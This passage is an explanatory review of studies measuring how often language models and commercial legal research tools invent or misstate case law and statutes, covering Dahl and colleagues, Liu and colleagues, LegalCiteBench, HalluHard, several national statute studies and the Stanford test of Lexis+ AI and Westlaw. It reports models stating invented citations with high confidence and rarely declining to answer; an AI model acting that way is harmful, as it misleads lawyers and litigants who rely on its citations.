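| What is its central holding? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

The affirm-or-reverse question had only two answers, because the researchers had removed cases with mixed outcomes, so GPT-4 did little better than random guessing. It did about as badly when asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agree, getting 45% wrong. The figures for holdings are minimums because they come from counting self-contradictions. They also use a smaller sample of 100 cases per level.

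Some of these rates depend heavily on the prompt. All except those for holdings come from prompts that began with three sample questions and answers. Dahl and colleagues report that the samples made no substantial difference, but without them GPT-4's error rate on quotations from appeals decisions was 0.1% instead of 64%. GPT-4 can't have quoted thousands of obscure opinions correctly, so it must have declined nearly every time without the samples, and the samples got it to answer.

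The overall 58% also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-4 did well when asked whether a case was real, but the correct answer was always "yes". Without that task, the simple average of its published rates is roughly 65%.

### Which cases the models knew

Across the pooled tasks, all four models did best on Supreme Court decisions and worst on district court decisions. Part of the gap arises because the Supreme Court is easier to identify. Only its decisions appear in the United States Reports, so the citation in the prompt reveals the court. For the other two levels, the model had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts. The question about a case's holding gives no such advantage, yet GPT-4 still contradicted itself less often about Supreme Court cases. On that question, the difference between appeals and district courts is too small to mean much with 100 cases each.

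Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on the Second, Third and First Circuits in the north-east. They did worse on the circuits in the middle of the country and worst on the D.C. Circuit. Dahl and colleagues think the pattern mostly reflects how influential each court is, though lawyers generally consider the D.C. Circuit the most influential. The differences were modest. With all four models pooled and older cases excluded, the scale on the researchers' map runs only from 68% to 76%.

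A case's prominence made a bigger difference than whether the Supreme Court had decided it. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court decisions with PageRank, which scores a case highly if many other cases cite it, especially cases that are themselves much cited. Error rates fell as prominence rose, and for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 they fell sharply above about the 90th percentile. Niimi found a similar pattern in academic references.

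The models also did worst on the Court's oldest and newest decisions, and best on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. The weakness on new decisions matches Naser's results for recent academic papers. Lawyers often need recent law, and they can't assume that a model knows it better than old law.

When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, each model named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion. PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents, including the one in *Dred Scott*. These errors are hard to spot because the names belong to real justices who wrote many opinions.

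### Overconfidence

Wrong answers would do less harm if the models' confidence in them were visibly low. To measure confidence, Dahl and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, with some randomness, and counted how many matched the model's main answer. If eight of the ten named the same judge as the main answer, the model's confidence was 80%.

They then calculated the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

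calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and gets 60% of those right. It is 30% confident in the other half and gets 20% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

GPT-4's calibration error was almost the same, at 0.190. PaLM 2 scored 0.057, GPT-3.5 0.099 and Llama 2 0.421, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the models, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did. When GPT-4 was asked who wrote Supreme Court opinions, its calibration error was about 0.45, which means it often gave the same wrong name repeatedly.

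A model can have a low calibration error without knowing the law. PaLM 2 got practically every district court citation wrong, yet its calibration error on that task was at most 0.002. Its ten extra answers must have differed nearly every time, so its measured confidence was as low as its accuracy.

### What the 58% does not measure

The 58% figure for GPT-4 is the share of questions it answered wrongly, not the share of its cited cases that were invented. In nearly all of the tasks, the researchers gave the model a real case and asked for a fact about it, so a typical error was naming the wrong judge or outcome. Only two tasks required the model to produce a citation, and neither counted invented cases. One asked for the reporter citation of a real case. The other asked for any case that an opinion cites, and even a famous real decision counted as wrong if the opinion did not cite it.

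The cases were also sampled at random, so few users will ever ask about most of the 15,000 decisions. A model drafting a brief, by contrast, chooses which cases to cite, and it can choose landmarks that appeared thousands of times in its training data. The 58% is a reasonable guide for someone who asks a 2023 chatbot about an ordinary federal case by name. Researchers have to examine drafts to find out what share of their citations are invented.

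### Eight ChatGPT models writing court documents

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They ranged from a November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The researchers collected real filings that contained AI-generated false citations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. They gave all eight models the same 92 prompts.

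Both published prompts are requests for an objection, for the same plaintiff, to a judge's recommendation that she pay court fees. One lists facts about her family's finances and tells the model to cite relevant cases, and the other gives different facts. The 92 prompts may therefore cover considerably fewer than 92 separate legal problems.

The models produced over 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document if each model answered each prompt once. Liu and colleagues looked up the citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations led to no case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

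The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model wrote about 1,000 citations, about a dozen of GPT-4o's were false, compared with about 66 of GPT-5.1's. Liu and colleagues tested the difference by repeatedly resampling their data and reported a p-value of 0.001. OpenAI changed many other things between the two releases, so we can't tell from this experiment why GPT-5.1 did worse.

The models Liu and colleagues tested probably could not search the web, though the paper does not say. Its May 2026 version lists the models under names such as "gpt-3.5-turbo-1106", which developers use when they call a model from their own software. A model used that way normally searches only if the developer gives it a search tool. The paper lists search tools for a separate experiment on detecting false citations but mentions none for this one. The rates are therefore best read as rates for answers from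 memory, and someone using the ChatGPT website with search on might get different results.

The choice of free models also limits the conclusion. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary for general readers, that rates in free or low-cost models are "likely not improving". These models are sensible ones to study because people without a lawyer are likely to use them, but the result does not show that the strongest paid models have stopped improving.

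### More citations, and less famous ones

Newer models cite more cases per document, so a lower error rate does not always mean fewer false citations. Suppose an old model cites five cases and gets 25% wrong, while a new one cites twenty and gets 6.57% wrong. Both average about 1.3 false citations per document, but the new model's reader has four times as many citations to check.

GPT-3.5 relied mostly on landmark cases. Half of the cases it cited had more than 500 later citations each, whereas the median for one GPT-4o release was only 105. A less famous case may suit the facts of a dispute better, but it takes more work to verify, and a judge is less likely to know it.

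GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rate of false citations, while GPT-3.5 kept to landmark cases and had the highest. The figures therefore don't support the obscurity of the cases as a full explanation for the differences between older and newer models. A single model may still be more likely to get obscure cases wrong, as Dahl and colleagues' results on prominence suggest. Testing that would require knowing how famous the real case behind each false citation is, and many false citations don't correspond to any real case.

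### Why the two studies do not form a trend

A chart that ran from GPT-4's 58% to GPT-4o's 1.23% and GPT-5.1's 6.57% would show a spectacular improvement followed by a small relapse. The first part would be an artefact, because the two studies measured different things:

| | Dahl and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cases | The researchers, at random | The model |
| What the model wrote | A short answer about a given case | A court document |
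| What counted as an error | A wrong answer | A nonexistent case, or a name that does not match its number |
| What the percentage is a share of | Questions | Citations |
| Result for GPT-3.5 | 69% | About 25% |

The last row is the best evidence that the tests differ. Both teams tested GPT-3.5, in releases only months apart, yet one rate is nearly three times the other. The different releases may explain some of the gap, but the tasks are a much more likely cause. GPT-4 was not among the eight models in the later study, so nobody knows how it would have scored there.

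Liu and colleagues' figures for the eight models can be compared with one another because every model had the same prompts and the same rules. However, the figures don't include real cases that a model misdescribed.

### Naming the cases that a court relied on

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, reversed Dahl and colleagues' approach by describing a legal problem and asking the model to supply the cases. They used language models to turn each of 1,000 recent American opinions into short questions from a lawyer, such as what to cite for a passenger whose car the police searched without a warrant. They compared each answer with the list of cases in the original opinion.

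Without search, all 21 models scored below 7 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.8. Size helped only a little. Llama 3.1 scored 3.8 with 70 billion weights and 1.5 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, a model trained specially on legal text, also scored 3.8.

These scores sound worse than they are. The measure, called F1, combines precision, the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list, with recall, the share of the court's list that the model found:

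F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a court cited 40 cases and a model named ten of them and no others, its precision would be 100%, its recall 25% and its score only 40. A model could also name ten real and useful cases that this court happened not to cite, and score zero. Reviewers checked a sample of the unmatched citations by hand to separate invented cases from real ones, but Chen and colleagues published no counts, so the benchmark gives no rate of invention.

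Its clearest finding is that the models hardly ever declined to answer. For 20 of the 21 models, over 94% of the answers that scored 40 or less named at least one specific case. For GPT-5-mini, 89% did. Chen and colleagues call this the "misleading answer rate", though the ten correct cases in the example above would also count as misleading. The prompt also told the models to list the relevant cases directly, which discouraged answers that expressed doubt.

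Adding an instruction not to guess reduced misleading answers from three small open models, but by different amounts. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. Correct citations remained close to zero for all three.

The models did much better, with scores from 67 to 96, when asked whether a given case was the right one to cite. Chen and colleagues conclude that checking citations is easier than producing them, which is plausible. But their published example names the correct case in its first sentence and then asks whether the lawyer may cite a different, unrelated one, so a model can answer without remembering either case.

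### Models released since GPT-5.1

No one appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' count, with or without search, on a model released after GPT-5.1, so it is unknown how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 invent cases in a draft. Demir tested models from that period but gave them real holdings to choose from. In November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 current models that answered from memory, but the test covered Thai statutes.

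Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement for American law in *HalluHard*, which tested several models released shortly after GPT-5.1. They took 100 legal questions, mostly from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A grading program then searched the web for each source and marked the claim false if the source was wrong or did not support it.

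| Model | False legal claims, no search | False legal claims, with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | Not tested |

The figures in the table count real sources that don't support the claim as well as invented ones. Fan and colleagues separate these two errors only for questions about scientific papers. On those questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a wrong reference for 28% of its claims without search and 6% with it, while unsupported content fell only from 74% to 52%. They also found that unsupported content was far more common than wrong references in every subject they checked this way. The share of invented legal sources was therefore probably well below the figures in the table.

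Search helped less in law than elsewhere. It lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 84% to 30% on scientific papers, but only from 45% to 33% on legal questions. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Part of the problem may be that the grading program could read only what it found on the open web. Many court opinions are available only in paid databases, so the program may have rejected some true legal claims. Fan and colleagues compared its grades with those of human graders only on scientific papers, where they agreed on 97% of references and 88% of content.

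Reasoning before answering lowered GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate did not fall consistently as reasoning increased. It was 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. This is another reason to be careful when comparing models. If a study changes both the model and the amount of reasoning, readers can't tell which made the difference.

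Error rates on the legal questions also rose during the conversation, from the first answer to the third. Across the subjects with citations, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A false citation stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, so a user who keeps asking for more detail about an invented case may only get more false information.

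Fan and colleagues also asked models about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up, and gave more false answers when it was real. The researchers suggest that an obscure item appears just enough in the training text to encourage a guess. If the same is true of case law, a chatbot may admit ignorance more often when a lawyer tests it with an invented case than when the lawyer needs a real but minor decision.

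## Are statutes invented as often as cases, and does the country or language matter?

Language models seem to invent statutes much less often than cases. When a law graduate checked three models' answers to Japanese bar exam questions, two-thirds of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with about one in seven mentions of laws. Models also often cite a real provision that doesn't say what they claim. How often this happens depends heavily on which country's law the question is about, and apparently much less on the question's language.

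### How statutes differ from cases

Language models should memorize statutes more easily than cases because there are fewer statutes and lawyers cite the same provisions repeatedly. The Thai benchmark NitiBench+, by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, includes 106,041 statute sections, but the courts in its 1,670 cases cited only 3,006 of them.

A statute also numbers its provisions in order. Saudi Arabia's data protection law has 43 articles, so a guessed number from 1 to 43 will match a real article, except for one that a later decree repealed. A guessed volume and page for a case hardly ever leads to a case with the right name. A test that counts only nonexistent authorities will therefore make a model look more accurate on statutes than on cases, even if it remembers statutes no better.

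On the other hand, legislatures amend and repeal statutes, and each country has its own, so a real provision can be the wrong one in several ways. The first example in the table comes from *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) and the next two from *LexAgentHallu* (2026). The fourth is from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, and the last from Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*

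| Error | Example | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented law | "Air Protection Act" instead of the Clean Air Act | Look up the name |
| Invented section of a real law | Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles | Look up the number |
| Wrong section of a real law | Article 1062 of that code, on joint marital property, cited for joint marital debts | Read the article |
| Wrong version | A 2021 law applied to a guarantee from 2016 | Compare the dates of the facts and the law |
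| Wrong country | American unemployment insurance rules for someone in Germany | Know where the user lives |

### Laws and precedents in the same answers

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 Japanese bar exams to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question under three prompts, giving 189 answers in total. The first prompt contained only the question, the second added sample questions and answers, and the third also added the text of relevant statutes. A law graduate marked a mention of a source as false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if it quoted something that contradicted the source.

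Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 381 were false (14.8%), compared with 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%). This gap probably overstates how much better the models remembered laws, because a guessed article number often matches a real article and would not be counted as false. The totals also depend heavily on o3, which made 60% of all the mentions and 80% of the false ones. Choi and colleagues do not report how often each model's precedents were false.

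The next table shows how the share of false mentions changed with the prompt, with laws and precedents combined.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

Adding the statutes helped Claude 3 Opus most, cutting its false mentions from 53 to 18. GPT-4o made 17 false mentions, up from 16, and its rate fell only because it mentioned more laws and precedents overall. The figures combine laws and precedents, so they don't show whether the statute text also made the models invent fewer precedents.

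### Invented sections of Thai law

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested much newer models. They had 33 models answer questions about 500 Thai court decisions from memory, then looked up every section the models cited. They left out citations they could not check against their collection, such as those to ministerial regulations, so they did not count gaps in the collection as inventions.

Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. At the other extreme, 53.0% of the sections Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited did not exist.

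The 33 models produced 19,815 invented citations. Of these, 16,209 (82%) were to laws that do not exist, and the other 3,606 were to nonexistent sections of real laws. This split mainly reflects the weak models, because most of the invented laws came from Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and the related Nemotron 3 Nano, which answered each question three times, while the strongest models answered once.

A model that invents nothing can still cite the wrong sections. When answering from memory, no model scored above 0.60 for matching the sections the court had relied on, where 1 is a perfect match.

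The researchers then gave the models a tool for searching the law in force on the date of each decision. The 13 proprietary models and two DeepSeek models invented almost nothing with it, but some of the smaller models hardly used it. Qwen3-8B never searched, and 19.2% of the sections it cited did not exist. OpenThai 2.0 Legal never searched either, and 19.4% of its cited sections did not exist, although its developers had trained it further for Thai law.

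### Real provisions that say something else

Models cite the wrong provisions in other countries too. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without search. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only about half of the legal norms the models cited in written answers were correct, and the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. A language model graded the citations by comparing the answers with an expert's, so it may have marked some defensible alternatives as wrong.

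In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models of late 2024 to name and summarise a law that applied. Only 0.5% of the 900 answers named a law that did not exist. But two lawyers found the summary did not match the cited provision in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These figures include small slips, such as a reference to the neighbouring subsection. The rates for serious errors were 24%, 37% and 46%.

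### Saudi law and the GDPR

The difference between countries can be much larger. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, July 2026) compared Saudi Arabia's data protection law with the GDPR, the European Union's equivalent. Alrajeh asked three free models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Super) 120 questions, each in both Arabic and English. The models could always reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

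When Alrajeh asked which article covered a given matter, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. They rarely invented an article number. Most of their false citations were to real articles of the Saudi law on other subjects. When a question had a correct article, 40% of the wrong answers were within three articles of it. Random guessing among 43 articles would come that close about 14% of the time, so the models seem to have learned roughly where a rule was.

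Some questions were traps about provisions that did not exist. One asked which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline that appears only in the regulations made under it. The models correctly answered that no such article existed for 89% of the GDPR traps but only 50% of the Saudi ones. On deadlines found only in the regulations, they wrongly named an article of the law in six of nine answers. When asked about the repealed article, they made up content for it in two of four answers. They stated at least 80% confidence for 91% of the false citations, so their confidence was no help in spotting them.

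The language of the question made little difference. The models fell for 31% of the traps in Arabic and 30% in English. Across all the questions, two models did slightly better in English and one in Arabic. Because of usage limits on the free services, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 answers she had planned, so she could have missed a language effect of several points. The gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance, even in this small sample.

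### When the question names no country

Language matters more when the user does not say which country's law applies. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. When the models were told to give only one answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used mainland Chinese rules. American and Chinese models both showed this pattern. Without that instruction, answers to English prompts often compared several countries or stayed general.

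Wang and Suresh recorded which country's law each answer described but did not check whether the description was correct. A Chinese speaker in Germany could get an accurate account of Chinese law that is useless to them. Naming the country in the question should prevent most answers about the wrong country, though the model may still get that country's law wrong.

### Old and new versions

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, so the right text may be one that has since been replaced. Huang and colleagues tested this with Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, some of which applied the 2021 Civil Code and some the older statutes it replaced. They asked nine models which provisions governed each case. Every model scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the older law did. In most of the errors, the model cited the new code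 in an old-law case.

The models did not seem to lack knowledge of the older law. They were right 88% to 100% of the time when shown a provision and asked whether it came from the code or an earlier statute. This is easier than recalling the provision, and guessing would be right half the time. But a simple hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 13% to about 50%, so the model must have had knowledge it wasn't using. The same hint raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 2% to at most 13%.

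Using the wrong version of a statute can change the answer even if the section number is correct, as in the Thai case about a dead sister's old-age payment. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the sections that courts had cited, in either the old or the current text. When an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the models scored 0.45 points out of 10 lower with the current text than with the old text. When it had changed only the wording, their scores did not fall. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed.

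### Is rarely seen law the problem?

Alrajeh attributes the gap between the Saudi law and the GDPR to how much text about each law was in the models' training data. This is plausible, since the web contains a great deal of text about the GDPR. But the Saudi law is also newer, and a decree amended it, so some of the training text may describe an earlier version.

Curran and colleagues' results allow a comparison within one country. In their Sydney answers, the models cited Australia's Fair Work Act, a federal law, 33 times and made an error in 39% of them. They cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and got it wrong every time. Part of this gap comes from the subject, because housing questions had the most errors in all three cities. Comparing the same subject across cities removes that problem:

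| Subject | Main source of law in Sydney | Errors, Los Angeles | Errors, Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Federal | 43% | 41% |
| Family | Federal | 43% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | State | 41% | 68% |
| Housing | State | 55% | 79% |

Sydney's disadvantage was largest where state law applied. Curran and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text about the law of a single Australian state, but they could not inspect the training data and do not claim to have shown the cause.

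Chinese models also seem to know Chinese law better than other models do. In *CLaw*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the text of provisions from China's 306 national statutes and asked for the article numbers. The four Chinese models took the top four places, led by Doubao 1.5 Pro with 58.8%. Their developers may have trained them on more Chinese legal text, although one of the four, Qwen2.5-Max, scored only 24.1%.

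However, frequent repetition does not ensure that every model learns a provision. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, asked 32 models to recite the 100 provisions that German courts cite most, and scored how closely their wording matched the original, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 scored 90, but half of the models scored about 17 or less. The test measured exact wording, so a correct paraphrase would also score badly. Even so, a provision familiar to one model can be nearly unknown to another. The best models still invented almost no Thai sections, although Thai law presumably makes up a small part of their training text.

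These results support the claim that models make more mistakes about law they have seen less often, although none of the researchers counted how often a provision appeared in a model's training text. They provide little evidence about the stronger claim that models must invent facts they have seen only once, because an article of a national law probably appears on many websites. Mistakes about statutes are often citations to a real but wrong provision, which a program that only checks whether the provision exists would miss.

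## How often did the leading legal research tools hallucinate in the Stanford test?

In October 2023, LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI, a research assistant for lawyers, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". When Magesh and colleagues tested it the following spring, it hallucinated on 17% of their questions, meaning it stated something false or cited a source that did not support its answer. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool hallucinated on 33%. Both companies disputed the results, and part of the disagreement was about what they had promised.

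### What the companies promised

Five months before the launch, LexisNexis's Jeff Pfeifer said that no generative AI platform was "hallucination-free" and that the company wanted the lowest hallucination rate it could get, according to ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*. LexisNexis put "hallucination-free" in the headline of its October press release, but further down claimed only that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content".

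In 2024, the company's Serena Wellen raised the promise to "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" (Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*). In the same post, she wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that no such tool could be fully accurate. The two statements are compatible if the promise means only that a linked citation leads to a real document, but a lawyer who read the headline quickly could easily have taken it to mean more. A British version of the post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, omits "hallucination-free" from the quoted launch slogan, although Wellen still says the launch "raised some eyebrows".

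Even the narrow promise may not have held. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 Twitter post reporting that Lexis+ AI had cited cases supposedly decided in 2025, but they do not say whether those citations had links.

Thomson Reuters launched AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw in November 2023. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research* (2023), Erik Lindberg, a product director, said of ChatGPT's hallucinations, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". The same article tells lawyers to read the sources before relying on an answer. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023 for $650 million, made the broadest claim, that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". The Stanford researchers did not test CoCounsel, but Thomson Reuters later confirmed that the Westlaw tool they did test "leverages innovations in Casetext" (Artificial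 Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024)).

The most quoted claim came from Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, who said in a February 2024 podcast that retrieval-augmented generation "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) printed the whole passage, in which Dahn added that his team did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". He therefore probably meant invented authorities, not every kind of error. None of the companies published test results to support its claims.

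### The questions

Magesh and colleagues put together 202 open-ended questions and posted them to a public registry on 22 March 2024, before they ran the test. This prevented them from choosing questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

| Group | Questions | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Legal rules and doctrines, bar exam problems, how one case treated another | What are the four fair use factors? |
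| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | Points on which appeals courts disagree, recent changes, local court rules | Can private litigants in the Eighth Circuit sue under the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | Requests that rest on a mistake about the law | Find a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from someone's solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | The author, year or citation of a given case | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

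Forty of the questions came word for word from a bar exam course and an existing legal benchmark. The researchers wrote or adapted the other 162.

The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research could both search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only a library of about 90,000 guides, checklists and templates written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4 without search. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the search system added.

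The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation. They tested Lexis+ AI, Practical Law and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw between 23 and 27 May. They graded every answer by hand, and the grades for a regraded sample agreed with the originals at a kappa of 0.77.

Two details of the procedure affect the results slightly. The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary and to cite case law. This made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but it probably also led GPT-4 to answer some questions it would otherwise have declined. The researchers also reworded 15 questions after registering them, mostly to specify federal rather than state courts. Excluding those questions lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points and doesn't change the order of the tools.

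### The results

The table gives the number of questions out of 202. An incomplete answer is either a refusal or a correct answer without a supporting source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) |
| GPT-4 without search | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) |

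The percentages follow from the paper's counts. Its text differs by a point in places, for example giving 62% for Practical Law's incomplete answers.

All three commercial tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Westlaw also gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4 (85 compared with 98), so its lower hallucination rate came from giving more incomplete responses. The difference in accurate answers is small enough to be due to chance, but failing to beat GPT-4 on accuracy is still a poor result for a paid product with a legal database.

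This is partly because Westlaw's tool rarely answered simple questions about a case. It gave an incomplete answer to 23 of the 30 factual recall questions, including nine of the ten about who wrote an opinion and nine of the ten about the year of a decision. Anyone with a Westlaw subscription can find these facts in seconds by opening the case, so this weakness probably did little harm.

The hallucination rates for each group of questions are more informative:

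| Group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Jurisdiction or time | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

Practical Law's 5% on false premises means little, because it gave incomplete answers to 20 of those 22 questions.

Search helped most with law that GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned well. On eleven questions about recent changes in the law, GPT-4 hallucinated nine times, Westlaw six times and Lexis+ AI three times. On twenty questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, GPT-4 hallucinated sixteen times, Lexis+ AI eight times and Westlaw five times, though Westlaw also gave thirteen incomplete answers.

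On familiar law, Westlaw hallucinated more often than GPT-4. On twenty questions about well-established rules, such as the fair use factors, Westlaw hallucinated on nine, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none. On thirty questions taken from Supreme Court cases decided between 2000 and 2019, Westlaw hallucinated on fourteen, and GPT-4 and Lexis+ AI on seven each. These sets are too small to give reliable rates. They suggest that adding search to a model can make its answers worse when it could have answered correctly without search, though Lexis+ AI's results show that this is avoidable.

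### Counting only direct answers

Leaving out incomplete answers separates Practical Law from Lexis+ AI, and it also changes how Westlaw compares with GPT-4:

| Tool | Direct answers | Hallucinated | Share of direct answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 165 | 34 | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw | 151 | 66 | 44% | 350 words |
| Practical Law | 74 | 34 | 46% | 175 words |
| GPT-4 | 185 | 87 | 47% | Not given |

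Among direct answers, Practical Law drops from joint first to roughly level with GPT-4, and Westlaw is also roughly level with GPT-4. The differences between these three are well within the margin of error, while Lexis+ AI is clearly better than all of them. A lawyer who got a direct answer from Practical Law or Westlaw therefore had little more reason to trust it than an answer from GPT-4 without search.

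This comparison also has a weakness, because each tool answered a different set of questions. Practical Law's questions may have been easier or harder than GPT-4's. Magesh and colleagues attribute Practical Law's many incomplete answers to its small library. If they are right, the tool declined to answer when it found no guide on the subject, but it still misread some of the guides it did find.

Answer length also affects these rates. If errors were spread evenly through the text and Lexis+ AI's direct answers had been as long as Westlaw's, its rate would have been about 31% instead of 21%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length accounts for somewhat less than half of the gap between them. Practical Law's answers were half as long as Westlaw's, and the same adjustment would raise its rate from 46% to about 71%. These estimates are rough because errors do not spread evenly and the average lengths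 include some answers that the table leaves out.

A long answer may also contain more useful information, but the lawyer has to check every statement in it, which uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Which Thomson Reuters product?

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. It reported that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI answered 18% accurately.

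Critics said that this was not a fair comparison. Thomson Reuters told LawNext that Practical Law's tool was not meant for researching cases and statutes and that Westlaw's was "the right tool for this work". LawNext's Bob Ambrogi pointed out that the researchers had quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" remark against a product he had not been talking about. Practical Law's tool had answered as if Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw's tool about the same supposed dissent and got the correct answer, that she had not dissented.

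Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the paper, responded to the main complaint by saying that the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and that Thomson Reuters had not granted it. He thought this illustrated the lack of transparency that the paper was about. The researchers asked the Ginsburg question in a trial run before they drew up their list, so it does not count towards any of the rates.

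Thomson Reuters was right that a library of practice guides can't answer many questions about case law. That limit explains the 128 incomplete answers better than the 34 false ones, since the tool could have declined to answer those questions too. The company had also advertised that Practical Law helped lawyers "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" in all major practice areas.

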